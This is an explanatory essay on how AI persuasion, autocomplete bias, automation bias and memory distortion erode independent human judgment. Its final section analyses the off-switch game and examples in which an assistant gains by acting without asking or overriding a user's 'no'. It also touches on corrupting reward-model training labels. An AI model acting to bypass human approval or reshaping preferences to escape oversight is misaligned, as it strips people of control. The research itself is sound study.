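Later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find effects. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility towards the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. During the 2024 US presidential campaign, they moved such posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 people. Users who saw fewer of them felt warmer towards the other party, and users who saw more felt colder. Each change was small, about two points on a 100-point scale, but the reordering lasted only ten days.

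*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why the earlier experiments may have found nothing. In 2023, the researchers assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved towards more conservative positions on some subjects, including the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine. Their party identification and their feelings towards the other party did not change significantly. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

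According to the researchers, this happened because the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was turned off. An experiment that only turns an algorithm off can therefore miss changes the algorithm has already caused. The Facebook and Instagram users had spent years with algorithmic feeds before 2020, so the algorithm may already have affected their opinions, even though three months without it changed little. To measure that effect, researchers would have needed a record of the users' opinions from before they first saw the feed, or a similar group of people who had never used it.

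## Do people notice that AI has changed their opinion, and can they recall the old one?

People may still be able to report what they thought before an AI influenced them, even if nobody recorded it at the time. Suppose Ruth talks to a chatbot about the historical drama and now expects to give it 3.8 stars. If she can tell an auditor that she expected to give it 3.0 before the conversation, the auditor can recover her private signal. But she has to remember her earlier view, and she has little reason to mention it unless she realises that her view has changed.

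### How far chatbots move opinions

Most of the evidence concerns politics. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 91,000 conversations in which one of 19 language models tried to persuade a UK adult of an assigned position on a political issue. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The average version of the AI moved them by 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26.5.

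The models were most persuasive when they gave people a lot of information. A model told to present facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for one told only to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model information about the participant added less than half a point on average, although a chatbot could in theory use someone's values to overcome their resistance.

Overall, 81% of the models' claims were rated accurate in fact-checks, but the most persuasive versions tended to be less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, accuracy was 62% when its instructions emphasised information and 78% when they did not. The false claims were probably a by-product of making so many claims. When the researchers told a model to invent information, it made more false claims but was not significantly more persuasive.

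Shifts were smaller when Lin and colleagues studied the 2024 US presidential election, on which many people already had firm views, in a 2025 *Nature* paper. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that more than 2,300 Americans talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Harris voters moved almost 4 points out of 100 towards Trump after talking to his chatbot, and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after talking to hers. In similar experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, chatbots moved opponents of a candidate by about 10 points. All of these people knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), so knowing that an AI will try to persuade you is not enough to resist it.

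AI persuades better than skilled people do, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had 4,055 people discuss policy issues with AI models or with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. In the first two experiments, the AI moved opinions by 13.9 points on average. The debaters moved them by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after practising against the same AI. The AI's lead disappeared when the researchers limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and developers have released stronger ones since.

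### How long the change lasts

Researchers have asked some of the participants for their opinions again, between one month and ten months later.

| Persuader and subject | Time until the follow-up | Share of the effect left |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on UK policy | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Chatbots on US presidential candidates | 1 month | about a third |
| Several AI models on UK policy | 5 to 10 months | 14% |
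| Human persuaders on UK policy | 5 to 10 months | 5% |

The US election figure comes from *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), a commentary on Lin's paper. The last two rows come from the 2026 experiments, in which 2,782 people rated the same statements again. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which could be chance.

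Some of the effect lasts for months, which suggests that people's opinions changed and not just their answers. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that someone who agreed with the chatbot only to please the researchers would be unlikely to give the same answer ten months later.

Because the AI's influence fades, an auditor can recover much of people's old opinion by waiting and asking again, without anyone having to recall it. But this works only if the AI doesn't influence them again in the meantime, and someone who talks to a chatbot every day may never go ten months without its influence. Waiting also wouldn't work for Ruth's expectations of a film, because she will probably have watched it by then.

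### Writing with a biased assistant

Writing assistants that suggest how to continue a sentence influence people less visibly than chatbots that argue for a position. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one answer. It changed the opinions people expressed in their posts and in a survey afterwards. Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased or that it was influencing them, according to AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023).

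Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up in 2026 with two experiments on more than 2,500 people, described in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, then rated their position from 1 to 5. Those who had seen biased suggestions were almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who had written alone. This shift, nearly an eighth of the scale, is about as large as the one chatbots produce by arguing openly. People who had accepted none of the suggestions also moved, so the effect did not come only from people agreeing with what they had already written.

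About three quarters of the people who had AI help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. One possible reason is that people judge balance by their current opinions, so a text looks more balanced to someone it has already persuaded.

The researchers told some participants about the AI's bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that both groups' opinions still shifted. Even a participant who believes such a warning cannot correct for the bias unless she knows how far it has moved her opinion, just as the auditor needed to know how much weight Ruth gave to advice. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, now writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help, which gives him a record to compare with his later views.

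### Memory for earlier opinions

People without such a record have to rely on memory, which tends to match their present opinion. In *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, Wolfe and Williams (2018) measured how closely the two match, using a printed text instead of an AI. Students rated on a nine-point scale whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. The researchers invited only those who chose one of the three lowest or three highest ratings. Six to eleven weeks later, these students read a text of about 1,900 words that argued for one side, then gave their current opinion and tried to recall their original answer.

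In the table, 1 is the strongest form of the opinion a student started with, and 9 is the strongest form of the opposite opinion.

| Experiment and text | Original answer | Answer after reading | Recalled original answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, text contradicted them | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| First, text agreed with them | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Second, text contradicted them | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
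| Second, text agreed with them | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

Students who read a text contradicting their opinion misremembered their old opinion as being about three quarters of the way towards their new one. Every student had originally answered between 1 and 3 on this scale, but the average answer recalled in these groups was about 3.5.

The text did not cause all of this error. People who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time, and students who read a text that agreed with them also became milder and misremembered their old opinions. Subtracting these students' changes leaves recollections about two thirds of the way from the old opinion to the new one in both experiments.

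If Ruth's memory worked like this, her recollection would contain more of her private signal than her present opinion does, but not all of it. At a weight on advice of 0.8, her view moves from 3.0 to 3.8, and she would recall her old view as about 3.5. In the linear model, an auditor could explain about 32% of the system's error using her recollection, compared with 12% using her current rating. This assumes that remembering adds no noise beyond the usual reporting noise, which is optimistic. If the noise variance rose from 0.25 to about 1.4, her recollection would be no more useful than her current rating.

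Bem and McConnell found the same bias in 1970, as did Goethals and Reckman in 1973. In the 1973 study, high school students discussed busing as a means of racial integration. The students in each group agreed with each other, but one person secretly working for the researchers argued for the other side. The students moved towards that person's position. The opinions they then recalled as their original ones were closer to their new opinions than to those they had first given. Later research found similar errors in people's memories of their political opinions and of how satisfied they had been with a relationship.

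The psychologist Michael Ross proposed that people reconstruct an earlier opinion by starting from their present one and asking whether they are likely to have changed. If they assume their opinions are stable, they conclude that they always thought roughly what they think now. Wolfe and Williams add that some of their students may have had no settled opinion to remember, because they made one up for the first survey. Understanding the text better did not protect students from the error. In a later experiment, it also made no difference whether people recalled their old opinion before or after stating the new one.

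People can also report changes that did not happen. In some studies, people who read arguments on both sides of a controversy said their views had become more extreme, but comparing ratings from before and after reading usually does not show this. Asking users whether an AI has changed their mind is therefore a poor substitute for asking what they think before they use it.

### Defending a choice one never made

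People can miss gradual changes, but they can also fail to notice when someone reverses a choice they made moments earlier, which psychologists call *choice blindness*. Johansson and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose between faces and then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many explained in detail why they preferred the face they had rejected. In a later study of moral and political attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

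*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested whether people notice when their choice between two AI answers is swapped. Fifty participants each saw 20 pairs of answers and picked the better one, as the raters who help to train chatbots do. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the rejected answer as the one they had selected and asked them to justify it. Participants objected to only 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected. One participant rejected an answer that described Lucifer as a planet, then defended it as specific and accurate.

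The 9% figure includes only explicit objections, and some people probably noticed more than they wrote. Forty percent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had never objected described the manipulation in a final questionnaire. Some of the other justifications fitted the answer the person had actually chosen. Many participants may also have cared little which answer won. Participants' choices matched the labels in the original dataset only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

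Forgetting does not seem to be the main cause of choice blindness. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports an experiment in which researchers altered some of the sympathy ratings people had given. People later recalled their original rating exactly in 46% of cases, whether or not the researchers had altered it. They gave the altered rating as their own in fewer than 3%. So people who fail to object can still have their original judgment, and an auditor may get it by asking directly. The spanking experiments were different because the students had changed their minds.

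Wu's swaps also came after people had chosen, so a developer who stored the original choices would have lost no information. The experiment shows that asking people to explain or confirm a stored choice is a weak check on it, not that ordinary ratings are wrong. If a chatbot that keeps notes on its users wrongly tells Ruth that she prefers slow dramas, she may accept the note and even give reasons for the preference.

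A false record of someone's preference can also become true if the person comes to hold that preference. Wu cites experiments in which people went on to prefer the faces they wrongly believed they had chosen, and in which reversing people's answers about politics changed how they intended to vote.

If false choices got into training data, a developer could easily miss them. Wu deliberately swapped some of the human choices from which reward models learn to score AI answers. Swapping 10% of them lowered one model's accuracy on new comparisons by only 0.9 percentage points. But swapping between a sixth and a third, depending on the model, halved the average difference between the scores of good and bad answers.

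### When persuasion improves a person's judgment

An old opinion can be wrong, and AI can correct it. Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that a factual dialogue with a chatbot reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and later replications found the same. It would be odd to call this a loss, because a belief that the moon landings were fake, for example, rarely rests on evidence that only the believer has, so giving it up removes no information advantage.

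But the facts a chatbot supplies don't help people catch its errors. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that people could barely tell true claims from false ones. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. False claims were also about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. The researchers cite other work in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. People who accept whatever an accurate system tells them will hold more accurate beliefs than before, but they will also repeat its mistakes.

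Influence adds information when it helps people use evidence the system lacks. Suppose a chatbot mentions that the historical drama has no music and hardly any dialogue for its first hour. Only Ruth knows that she has walked out of every film like that. She can combine the chatbot's fact with her own memory to conclude that she wouldn't enjoy the film, which may well move her away from the system's prediction.

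A conversation can teach Ruth about the film and also pull her towards the system's prediction. We can compare the two effects with the linear model. Suppose that learning about the film cuts the variance of Ruth's own mistake from 1 to 0.25, and that her remaining mistakes are still unrelated to the system's error.

| Weight on advice | Share of the system's error her report explains, without the facts | With the facts |
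|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

If Ruth had no conversation and ignored the system, her report would explain 44% of the system's error. A conversation that teaches her this much but also raises her weight on advice to 0.5 leaves that figure at 44%. An auditor learns more from her report than before if the weight is below 0.5, and less if it is above. At 0.8, the facts make Ruth a much better judge of the film, but her report passes hardly any of that improvement on to the auditor.

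Political opinions depend partly on facts, which an AI may know better than the person does, and partly on the person's own values, which she knows better. For example, whether someone supports a rent cap depends on how she thinks it would affect the housing supply and how much she values being able to stay in her neighbourhood. A chatbot that corrects her beliefs about supply without changing her values improves her judgment and preserves what she knows better than it does. But the persuasion experiments mostly measured agreement, and a 13-point shift in agreement doesn't show whether people's factual beliefs or their values changed. The success of factual arguments suggests that much of the change was in factual beliefs.

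Facts can still mislead if the system selects them. If the chatbot tells Ruth only the film's good points, her impression will be too high in the same cases where its prediction is too high. Her mistakes will then be correlated with the system's, and the gains in the table will shrink or disappear. In the political experiments, the researchers told the models to argue for one side, so the results are little evidence of how a chatbot that gave both sides would affect people's judgment.

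## Can people who have seen the AI's answer still spot its mistakes?

The persuasion experiments measured how far AI moves people's opinions. Opinions can't be checked against a known right answer, so the experiments couldn't count how many of the AI's mistakes people caught. Researchers can do this with tasks that have a known right answer, such as identifying the dog in a photograph or finding a tumour in a scan. They can also deliberately give people wrong advice and see who objects.

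### Better individuals, weaker groups

*Will humans-in-the-loop become borgs?* (Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, 2021) studies "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know that an AI does not. This is close to the information advantage, but it has to be measured from people's answers, which may leave out some of what they noticed.

In their experiment, 458 American crowdworkers classified the same 100 images. For each image they chose among ten classes, such as breeds of dog, with 13 sample pictures of each class to help them. Some people worked alone, some saw which class an AI had picked, and some also saw how certain the AI was. The AI was right about 77 of the images. Participants earned five cents per correct answer, so they had a reason to use the advice well.

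People working alone classified about 68 images correctly on average. When they saw the AI's pick, they classified about 80 correctly, slightly more than the AI itself. But their answers became more alike, and their unique human knowledge fell. When Fügener and colleagues used the data to simulate groups, the groups with AI advice were far less effective than the groups without it.

Fügener, Walzner and Gupta (2025) reused these data in *Roles of Artificial Intelligence in Collaboration with Humans*. Their online appendix shows where the groups lose accuracy, using equations that predict accuracy from c, the AI's certainty that its own pick is right. For ten people without AI, accuracy is 0.75 + 0.15c. For ten people who see the AI's pick, it is 0.20 + 0.83c. The table applies these and similar equations to three levels of certainty.

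| AI's certainty | One person alone | One person with the AI's pick | Ten people alone | Ten with the AI's pick | Ten with the pick and its certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 56% | 54% | 81% | 53% | 62% |
| 77% | 68% | 81% | 87% | 84% | 87% |
| 95% | 73% | 94% | 89% | 99% | 99% |

Advice helped everyone on images that were easy for the AI. On the hard ones, groups of ten without advice were right 81% of the time, while groups of ten that saw the AI's pick were right 53% of the time. The advised groups did no better than one advised person, because their members had all seen the same pick and tended to make the same mistakes. On images of average difficulty, advice helped groups of up to about six people and hurt larger ones. *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026) attributes this to the loss of unique human knowledge.

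The last column suggests people still had some of this knowledge. The AI's certainty doesn't show which of the other nine classes is right, yet seeing it raised the groups' accuracy on hard images from 53% to 62%. Some people had probably recognised the dog and chosen the AI's answer anyway, although others may have looked harder once they knew the AI was unsure. Fügener and colleagues also tested personalised advice, which worked well for both individuals and groups.

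### Radiologists with wrong advice

Experts should be harder to mislead than crowdworkers. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, or breast X-rays, on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram appeared beside a rating that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten of these ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

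*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a similar test with brain scans. Nine readers checked 20 scans for aneurysms (bulges in blood vessels), once with an AI and once without. The right half of the table shows how often they called a scan unremarkable when the AI's finding was a false alarm.

| Reader's experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Brain scans called unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans called unremarkable, AI false alarm |
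|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

Even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI was wrong. But the two mammogram columns compare right advice with wrong advice, so part of the gap reflects how much the right advice helped. The brain scans allow a better comparison, between readings with and without AI advice. False alarms from the AI badly misled inexperienced readers but did not mislead very experienced ones, although each group made only 30 such readings.

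In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) adds that the mammogram study used a simulated AI that made 12 errors in 40 cases, a far higher rate than that of systems in clinical use. The radiologists also knew that no patient would suffer from their mistakes. The study therefore shows that experts can be misled, but not how often this happens in hospitals.

An AI can also mislead by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found 71% without the AI and 39% with it. This study was small too, and AI errors were unusually common in its test set.

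Training people about AI doesn't reliably keep its mistakes from misleading them. In a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received a language model's suggestions with planted errors reasoned less accurately. The course may have helped somewhat, but the trial had no untrained physicians to compare them with. In another experiment, wrong advice harmed physicians' diagnoses to a similar extent whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert, so much of the effect may come from how people treat any source they trust.

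People who see an AI's answer can miss more of its errors and still get better results overall, because the AI catches things they would have missed. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening. Cancers that appeared between screenings were no more common with AI support. Overall rates like these are weak evidence of whether people can still spot the AI's mistakes, because that depends on the cancers the AI misses.

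### Who is the better judge?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

When people were better at the task than the AI, the combination beat both people alone and the AI alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. One set of experiments shows this contrast well because the AI was equally accurate in both tasks.

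| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the bird task, the AI made 27 errors per 100 images. People who saw its advice got 90 right, so they must have corrected at least 17 of these errors. In the hotel task, people alone did barely better than chance. They had little private information for the advice to suppress, and they overruled the AI more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. Across the experiments, showing people the AI's explanation or confidence did not significantly change how well people and the AI performed together.

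A more recent trial, which Sánchez reviews, fits this pattern. Physicians scored 76% on complex cases with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial didn't measure why, but the physicians clearly didn't adopt most of the model's better answers. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-4, so the AI is now the better judge on more and more tasks. If this pattern holds, human review on those tasks will often make final decisions worse than the AI's own, even if some of the reviewers' objections are correct.

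### Doubts that don't change the answer

Final decisions can hide doubts that people would express if asked. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) measured people's agreement with an AI separately from their final decisions. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores with its reasons, rated how much they agreed with each, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had planted errors by changing some of the AI's scores by at least two points, and 26 of these errors were usable.

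The experts' agreement averaged 2.73 out of 5 for planted errors and 3.85 for correct scores. A randomly chosen planted error had lower agreement than a randomly chosen correct score about 77% of the time. This figure is the ROC AUC, and it would be 50% if the experts couldn't tell the two apart. If an agreement of 1 or 2 counts as an objection, the experts objected to 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They objected to 29% of the errors that were off by two points and 55% of those that were off by four.

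But they rarely changed their own scores, revising 21% of them when the AI's score was a planted error and 17% when it was correct. An auditor who looked only at the revisions would see almost no difference between the two cases, but the agreement ratings reveal many of the errors.

The design made detection easier than it often is in practice. The experts had scored every video before they saw the AI's scores, so they had their own judgments to compare with the AI's. The researchers warned them that the assistant could be wrong and excluded planted errors that nobody could verify from the video. The experts agreed more with one another after seeing the AI's scores, as Fügener's participants did.

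Errors are also rarer in ordinary use. The AI's real scores differed from a researcher's reference scores by two points or more in 8% of cases. If an expert caught 44% of such errors and objected to 10% of the other scores, she would object to about 13 scores in every 100, and only three or four of those scores would have such an error.

Several experts together can do much better than one. If their reactions were independent, an auditor who checked every score that at least four of the 12 objected to would catch about 85% of the planted errors and check fewer than 3% of the correct scores. The real gain would be smaller, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. One biology video placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. The AI spotted the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct before they saw the AI's comments.

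In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested 2,784 people who had not formed a view beforehand. Participants checked numbers that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of greenhouse gas emissions in company reports. They saw each number alongside the table and said whether the number was correct.

| Error in the AI's number | Share that people caught |
|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes, such as mixed-up digits | 82% |
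| Number from the wrong year or category | 77% |
| Number that broke the rules for what counts | 31% |

People caught most errors that they could find by comparing the number with the table. They caught far fewer of the errors that they could find only by applying the rules, although the rules were on the screen. The task is hard, and the experiment had no group without AI suggestions, so the 31% may reflect gaps in people's understanding more than errors the AI made them overlook.

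People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors but also rejected more correct numbers. People let more errors through when they had to supply the right number after rejecting one. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants didn't help. Whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong also made no difference, so a few early mistakes may not be enough to make users careful.

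### Why form a view at all?

Everyone in these experiments had the image, scan or table in front of them. Outside an experiment, people can accept the AI's answer without looking, and they gain less from looking as the AI gets better.

The economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described the same problem for markets in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If prices revealed everything that informed traders knew, a trader who paid for research would do no better than one who read the price for free. Nobody would pay for research, and prices would have no information to reveal. So prices cannot be fully efficient when information is costly. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, random changes in supply keep the price from revealing everything, and traders buy research until the benefit only just covers the cost. When some traders buy it and others don't,

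Var(return | price) = e^(2ak) × Var(return | research)

where a measures how much traders dislike risk and k is the cost of the research. If ak is 0.1, someone who knows only the price faces about 22% more variance than someone who did the research. The price is only as informative as the cost of research allows.

Ruth makes a similar choice when she decides whether to watch a trailer. In the linear model, let s be the variance of the system's error, and let her own mistake have a variance of 1. If she watches the trailer and combines her impression with the prediction as well as possible, her expected squared error falls by

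s² / (1 + s)

At s = 1 this value is 0.5. If the system improves until s = 0.25, this value falls to 0.05. Cutting the system's error variance to a quarter of what it was therefore makes watching the trailer a tenth as useful to her.

Markets partly correct this problem. When fewer traders do research, prices become less accurate, which makes research profitable again. Ruth has less reason to start looking again, because her reactions help the site make better predictions for other people and she gets almost none of that benefit.

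Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, model what happens when many people face this choice. In their model, a good decision requires general knowledge, which a community shares, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. An investor, for example, needs to understand bonds and to know how much risk she can bear. When people make an effort to learn, they find out about their own situation and add a little to the community's general knowledge. An AI that gives accurate personal recommendations replaces this effort. Everyone makes better decisions at first, but people add less to the general knowledge, which the AI depends on too.

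In the researchers' model, if people readily reduce their effort and the AI is accurate enough, general knowledge eventually falls to zero, however much there was at the start. A more accurate AI can therefore leave people worse off in the long run, and making its recommendations less precise can prevent the collapse. Better sharing of what people learn makes a collapse less likely. The researchers also cite evidence that people now ask and answer fewer questions on Stack Overflow, a website for programmers, because they turn to AI instead. This supports the model's assumption that AI can replace contributions to shared knowledge, but it isn't evidence of a collapse.

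The prediction that knowledge falls to zero depends on the model's simplifications. Some general knowledge survives if AI systems can generate useful data themselves. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model assumes generations are identical and never overlap, and that everyone has the same preferences. In reality, older people can pass on what they learned before AI was available. Differences in taste could also slow the decline, because the AI predicts some people's tastes badly and those people still gain a lot from looking for themselves.

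People who have seen an AI's answer may not admit that they have no view of their own. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that advice has this effect even when it is wrong and people are rewarded for accuracy. An auditor who counts how many people agree with the AI will then mistake some who know nothing about the question for people who checked the answer.

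### Loss of skill

People who rely on AI may also become worse judges when they work without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors examine the bowel with a camera and look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez discusses a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors in four Polish centres that introduced AI for this task. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months after.

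The fall of six percentage points is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. The study also wasn't randomised, so the patients may have differed between the two periods, or something other than the AI may have changed. Sánchez calls the result an early signal that doesn't show whether any loss lasts or occurs in other specialties.

Beginners may instead benefit from AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who had learned with AI later performed better colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. This study was also retrospective and included only six doctors. Both results could be true, since AI could teach beginners what to look for and make experienced doctors less watchful.

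Loss of skill would be harder to fix than deference, because a doctor who had lost skill would be less accurate even if the hospital asked for her judgment before she saw the AI's answer.

### Is "useless" the right word?

In the two studies that tested the same readers with and without AI, wrong AI output led inexperienced brain-scan readers to lose about two thirds of the correct judgments they had made alone. Breast-screening readers lost a little under half, and very experienced brain-scan readers lost none. All of these samples were small, but every group still judged some cases correctly when the AI was wrong.

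A user's agreement is useless if they accepted the AI's answer without looking. Human review is also useless for errors that nobody involved could recognise, even without the AI's influence. But the responses of a whole population of users are seldom useless. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users copy the AI, and the other 100 object as often as the teaching experts did. A wrong answer would then draw about 44 objections and a correct one about 10. An auditor could easily see the difference if the objections were fairly independent and she knew how many to expect for a correct answer.

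Other people's objections can't reveal a mistake about Ruth's own taste, but in some ways she is well placed to catch it herself. People seem to know their own tastes better than recommenders do, so her task is more like identifying birds than spotting fake reviews. Once she has watched the film, she can compare the prediction with her own reaction, much as Beck's participants compared a number with a table. Displayed predictions also shifted ratings only modestly in the laboratory.

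She is more like an inexperienced radiologist when she has no settled taste in a genre. Questions of value can be even harder. To judge whether a rent cap fits her values, she may have to rely on the AI's account of what the cap would do, and she may be no better at checking that account than Beck's participants were at applying the emissions rules.

Without an answer key, an auditor also can't tell whether Ruth's objection corrects an AI error or is her own mistake. Researchers can get around this by planting false predictions, as they did on MovieLens. But Ruth may come to like slow dramas after accepting the AI's prediction that she does, and then checking it against her present taste would reveal no error. A tumour, by contrast, is still there after a radiologist agrees that the scan is clear.

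## Does a system have a reason to keep human judgment independent?

A recommender that shows people its predictions shifts their ratings, whether or not anyone intended it to. But developers build many AI systems to maximise a score, and influencing people can raise or lower that score. In this section, a system has a reason to preserve people's independent judgment if doing so raises its score. Whether it does depends on what the score measures.

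### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a game between a robot and a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's payoff is U, the action's value to the person, if the action goes ahead, and zero if the robot is off. The robot doesn't know U.

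Suppose an assistant can buy Ruth a non-refundable pass to a festival of historical dramas. Based on its records, the assistant estimates a 60% chance that the pass is worth +10 to her and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Buying it without asking is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the assistant asks first and Ruth knows whether she would enjoy the festival, she approves the purchase only if she would, so asking is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average.

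In general, let π(U) be the chance that the person allows an action worth U to her. The gain from asking is

Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative if the person allows exactly the actions that are good for her. If the robot also thinks the action could be either good or bad for her, Δ is positive, even when the robot is almost sure the action is good. The robot defers because her decision gives it information it lacks.

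That reason disappears if her decision no longer depends on U. Suppose the assistant's advice has persuaded some users to approve whatever it proposes.

| Users' decisions | Value of asking | Gain over not asking |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone judges for herself | 6 | 4 |
| Half approve everything | 4 | 2 |
| Everyone approves everything | 2 | 0 |
| Everyone tosses a coin | 1 | −1 |

If the time and annoyance of answering a question takes one point away from a user, the assistant does better not to ask once it has persuaded more than three quarters of users.

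An assistant of this kind has a reason to keep Ruth's judgment independent, because persuading her to approve everything lowers its expected payoff from 6 to 2. But this holds only while her tastes stay fixed. If the assistant could make her love the festival, the pass would always be worth +10 by her new tastes, so buying it would yield 10, compared with 6 for asking. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets this complication aside but warns that it may be important.

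### When asking stops being worthwhile

People also make mistakes. If Ruth is right about the pass with probability r, asking is worth 10r − 4, which beats buying without asking only if r is above 60%. If the assistant were 90% sure that she would enjoy the festival, she would have to be right more than 90% of the time for asking to be better. So the better a system predicts people, the more reliable they must be for it to gain by deferring to them.

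Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that deference is sometimes wrong. They say, for example, that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. They also show that a robot that is certain of U defers only to a perfectly rational person. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model where the robot estimates the person's preferences from what she communicates. When her rationality is limited, the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about her preferences.

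Neth shows that even a small chance of error can make it better for an assistant to act without asking the user. In the example, an assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel whose value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5 if her answer is always correct. If her answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being misleading, the assistant does better to book without asking. The assistant might mishear her, or she might be lying or deceiving herself. Persuasion is another source of misleading answers, so a system that persuades people weakens its own reason to consult them.

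Neth also distinguishes deferring to the user from learning from her. An assistant that can hear her answer and then decide for itself never expects to lose by listening, but it may act against what she says. If there is a 2% chance that her answer is misleading, a "no" lowers the chance that she wants the hotel from 90% to about 16%. The assistant still books it, because booking gains 45 if she likes the hotel and loses only 5 if she doesn't.

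Someone could object that a system should overrule answers that are probably wrong. Neth agrees that this can be reasonable if the system's initial beliefs about the person are reasonable. But the off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to make a system safe without anyone describing human preferences correctly in advance. If deference depends on the system's initial beliefs about those preferences, developers have to get those beliefs right instead, which is presumably just as hard.

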